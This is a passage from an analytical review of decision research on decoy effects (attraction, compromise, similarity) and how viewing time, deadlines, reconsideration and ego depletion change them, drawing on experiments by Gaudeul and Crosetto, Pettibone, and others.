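The rule in the last column is a Luce rule whose weights change with the menu. It produces a strong attraction effect, because the target would win half the time without the decoy. Gaudeul and Crosetto add a second race between the winner and the runner-up. If these are the target and the competitor, their speeds are now equal, and each wins half the time. In a simulation with other parameters, 54 percent of first choices went to the target, 42 percent to the competitor and 4 percent to the decoy. After 32 percent of those who first chose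 the target switched to the competitor, and 28 percent of those who first chose the competitor switched to the target, the target's lead fell from 12 points to 5.

The model reproduces the rise and fall of the effect but understates its size. The fall comes from the assumption that people drop the decoy before they reconsider. The decoy was still on the screen, though, and the experiment did not record whether anyone was still looking at it. The model also has no deliberate system and instead runs the same process twice, with fewer options the second time.

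#### An early click as a good bet

The payment scheme may have exaggerated the early effect. Someone who has noticed only that the target beats the decoy should click on the target at once, because otherwise the computer might give her the decoy. Clicking on the competitor would also avoid the decoy, but the target is usually the better choice. If three prices per litre are independent random draws, an option that beats one rival has a two-thirds chance of beating the other. Gaudeul and Crosetto's screens were symmetric, so beating the decoy did not make the target more likely to beat the competitor, but people bring habits from shops, where such comparisons are useful. Gaudeul and Crosetto also cite an argument by Howes and colleagues that context effects can be optimal when people judge options imprecisely.

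An early click might therefore be a sensible placeholder that the participant always meant to replace. Gaudeul and Crosetto accept that their design encourages this, but consider it a minor problem because shoppers in a hurry can reason the same way. Participants also clicked only once on about half of the screens in the second experiment, so many did not treat their first choice as provisional.

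#### A compromise effect in reverse

The second experiment also tested the similarity and compromise effects, both with equal prices per litre and with a price gap between the target and the competitor. The similarity effect appeared only in the first two and a half seconds, when few people had clicked, and ended slightly reversed. The compromise effect was reversed throughout, with people preferring the extreme offer to the middle one. This preference also rose and then fell, without disappearing. Gaudeul and Crosetto suspect that the unit price of an extreme offer is easier to work out. If so, the result reflects mental arithmetic more than compromise, and it cannot show how deliberation affects a taste for the middle option.

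### What happens under a deadline

Experimenters who impose deadlines find the opposite trend. In *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys*, Pettibone (2012) showed students three products, such as cars described by ride quality and miles per gallon. The numbers disappeared after 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds, and the students then had to choose as fast as they could, taking 0.9 seconds on average. One group of 79 saw attraction decoys and another of 83 saw compromise decoys.

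| Viewing time | Attraction effect | Compromise effect | Share choosing the attraction decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | not significant | not significant | 19% |
| 4 seconds | significant | not significant | 12.5% |
| 6 seconds | significant | significant | not reported |
| 8 seconds | significant | significant | 6% |

Across all viewing times, students chose the attraction target 56 percent of the time and its competitor 31 percent. For compromise, the shares were 39 and 31 percent. Pettibone estimates that the target's lead grew by about 5 points per second of viewing for attraction and 6 for compromise.

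Students who have seen the products for only two seconds may be guessing. The decoy gives a rough estimate of how many do, because nobody who understood the screen should choose it. If every choice of the decoy is a guess, and guesses fall equally on the three options, then guesses make up 57 percent of choices at 2 seconds and 18 percent at 8 seconds. The share of genuine choices then rises from 43 to 82 percent, which alone would roughly double the target's lead over the competitor. The trend Pettibone fitted implies that the lead roughly quadrupled, from about 10 to about 40 points. Pettibone removed the estimated guesses in a similar way and found that the target still gained on the competitor with time. The decline in guessing therefore explains part of the growth in the lead, but probably not all of it.

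An earlier experiment by Dhar, Nowlis and Sherman found a smaller compromise effect when people had 15 seconds to choose than when they had no time limit. Spektor and colleagues report that a 1.5-second limit practically eliminated the attraction effect when colours and angles represented the attributes.

Gaudeul and Crosetto cite Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote's experiments as further evidence that attraction grows with time, but those experiments tested only the similarity effect. In one, 47 students judged criminal suspects after seeing the evidence for 1, 2 or 5 seconds. In the other, 47 students judged rectangles after 250, 400 or 800 milliseconds. The similarity effect grew with time in both. On control questions about the suspects, correct choices rose from 40 to 61 percent, where guessing would give 33. Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote's model, in which each option starts with a random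 advantage that matters less as evidence accumulates, predicts that attraction and compromise also grow.

### When people choose their own time

A deadline also cuts off reading, so choices made under one may reveal little about how people choose when they can stop whenever they want. Cataldo and Cohen (2021) used data from eight experiments to compare each person's fast choices with the same person's slow ones. According to Spektor and colleagues, the attraction effect was reversed in very fast choices and became the usual effect as choices took longer, mainly because people chose the competitor less often. The compromise effect developed in the same way, but later. The similarity effect was present from the start and reversed as choices took longer.

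These trends did not depend on whether options appeared in rows or columns, although the layout changed how often people chose each option overall. In tasks with a correct answer, such as judging rectangles, the trends went in the same direction but were much weaker.

Spektor and colleagues suggest that these effects depend on how precisely people perceive the options. The similarity effect requires only a rough sense that two options are alike, whereas the attraction effect requires people to see that one option is better. Suppose a decoy is one unit worse than the target on both attributes, and people perceive each value with a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 units, the target looks better on both attributes only 41 percent of the time. If a longer look cuts the standard deviation to half a unit, the target looks better on both 85 percent of the time. Until people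 can see that the target is better, the decoy is just a similar option that takes choices from the target, which would explain why the attraction effect starts out reversed.

Eye movements are consistent with the idea that the attraction effect depends on comparing the target with the decoy. Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, report that people look back and forth between pairs of options on one attribute at a time, most often between the two most similar options. When there is an attraction decoy, those two are the target and the decoy.

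### Can the two results fit together?

The simplest way to reconcile the results is that the attraction effect grows for several seconds, while people notice which option beats which, and shrinks later if they go on to calculate. The experiments cover different parts of this process. Gaudeul and Crosetto's participants first clicked after viewing the offers for 6 to 8 seconds, including two seconds before they could click, and clicked a second time after about 11. Pettibone's students had at most 8 seconds, so they never reached the stage at which Gaudeul and Crosetto's participants changed their minds, and their choices were final.

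This account also explains why ordinary experiments without a deadline find strong effects. In a preliminary study with the same products, Pettibone's students took about 8 seconds on average with no time limit, so most people would choose when the effects are near their peak. Gaudeul and Crosetto's participants had to stay on each screen for 20 seconds, so reconsidering took no extra time. A shopper who could move on to the next purchase might not bother to reconsider.

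But elapsed time cannot be the whole explanation. In Cataldo and Cohen's data, the share of people's first choices that go to the target changes with time even within one person. Gaudeul and Crosetto found no such change in their participants' first clicks, and their model rules it out. The two-second preview may have removed the very fast choices in which attraction is reversed, or each person may have faced too few screens to reveal a trend. A dissertation, *A Flexible Comparison Process as a Critical Mechanism for Context Effects* (2019), fitted four models to choices and response times. The model that Gaudeul and Crosetto build on matched the average choice shares best, but it could not reproduce the shift in people's preferences from competitor to target as they take longer. Two models in which preferences shift during the decision did better.

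The tasks also differ in whether they have a correct answer, which probably matters more than the time allowed. Ten seconds of arithmetic can find the cheapest fuel offer, but arithmetic can't establish whether a smoother ride is worth a few miles per gallon, and Pettibone had matched his products so that people found them equally attractive. When there is nothing to calculate, a person who keeps looking may only notice again that the target beats the decoy. The weaker trends in Cataldo and Cohen's tasks with correct answers fit this explanation, as does the first fuel experiment, in which attraction persisted when the prices were equal. The second fuel experiment fits less well, because the effect fell even when the prices were equal.

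An experimenter could test the explanation by using Pettibone's products under Gaudeul and Crosetto's rules. Participants would have 20 seconds to choose, could revise their choice freely, and would have a chance of receiving the product they had selected at a random second. Ratings collected beforehand would identify some products that the participant finds equally attractive and others that are clearly unequal. If elapsed time matters most, the attraction effect should fall for both kinds. If calculation matters most, the effect should fall little for the equally attractive products. It might fall for the unequal ones, but only if people can work out their own preferences the way they work out a price per litre.

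### Tired and distracted people

Some experimenters have tried to weaken deliberation directly. Gaudeul and Crosetto report that Masicampo and Baumeister (2008) and Pocheptsova and colleagues (2009) found a larger attraction effect among people who had just completed a task that required self-control. According to the theory of *ego depletion*, such a task uses up a mental resource that deliberation also needs. Mao and Oppewal (2012) found a larger effect among people who say they rely on intuition.

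The depletion results are now weak evidence, because Hagger's large replication found almost no depletion. The replication did not measure the attraction effect, so it does not directly refute the two studies, but it suggests that their method may not have weakened deliberation. In that case, something else, perhaps chance, produced the larger attraction effect. Mao and Oppewal's result does not depend on depletion, but people who say they rely on intuition may also differ from others in their interest in the task or their skill with numbers.

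Even taken at face value, the depletion studies are hard to reconcile with the deadline studies. If tiredness and time pressure both make people choose by intuition, they should change the attraction effect in the same direction, but tiredness apparently enlarged it and time pressure shrank it. Possibly, tired people can still read the screen, whereas people with two seconds may not finish reading it. If so, deadlines are a poor way to isolate intuition in this kind of choice.

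A separate question is whether mental load makes people's choices less consistent with any preference ranking. Shiv and Fedorikhin's cake experiment cannot be used to test this, because a single choice between cake and fruit salad always fits some ranking. An experimenter would have to give many overlapping menus to people with and without load and compare how consistent their choices are.

The closest evidence comes from experiments by Benjamin and colleagues and by Nielsen and Rehbeck, which Gaudeul and Crosetto cite. People chose among lotteries and could then revise their choices. The revised choices were more consistent with the axioms of expected utility. However, the experimenters had first pointed out where the original choices broke the axioms, so the improvement may be due to the explanation rather than the extra thought.

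### Does intuition cause context effects?

The claim that intuition produces context effects and deliberation removes them is at best partly right for the attraction effect and has little support for the compromise effect. The best evidence that reconsideration can remove the attraction effect comes from experiments by Gaudeul and Crosetto. They limit this conclusion to tasks in which one option is objectively best, and leave open whether choices based on taste would follow the same pattern.

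The evidence that the effects *begin* with intuition is much weaker. An effect that is absent after two seconds of viewing and reversed in a person's fastest choices is not an automatic first reaction in the usual sense. For the attraction effect, people first have to notice that one option beats another. The compromise effect seems to take even longer because they have to compare all three options. The similarity effect comes closest to an immediate reaction, since it appears after a quarter of a second, but it hardly appeared at all in the fuel experiment.

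Some findings suggest that more thought can strengthen the attraction and compromise effects. Simonson found that people who chose the compromise option explained their reasoning at greater length, and that having to justify a choice strengthened the attraction effect. In *Giving more detailed information about health insurance encourages consumers to choose compromise* (2023), people who saw more detail about insurance plans were more likely to choose the medium level of cover. People who expect to defend a choice may look for reasons, and "it beats that one" or "it is not extreme" are easy reasons to find. These findings fit de Clippel and Eliaz's account, in which the effects arise when a person tries to settle a conflict between two criteria, better than the idea that the effects are impulses that deliberation overrules.

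Time pressure also affects attraction and compromise effects differently from framing effects, which grew stronger under one-second limits. A frame such as "Keep $36" can influence someone who has looked at a single option, but a decoy matters only to someone who has compared at least two. A modeler therefore cannot assume that a deadline only lowers the cognitive weight. If Pettibone's students had followed the menu-dependent version of the fixed mixture, a short deadline would have changed both how well they perceived the options and how often they deliberated. An estimate of α that ignored this would attribute to intuition some choices that people made because they hadn't finished reading the options.
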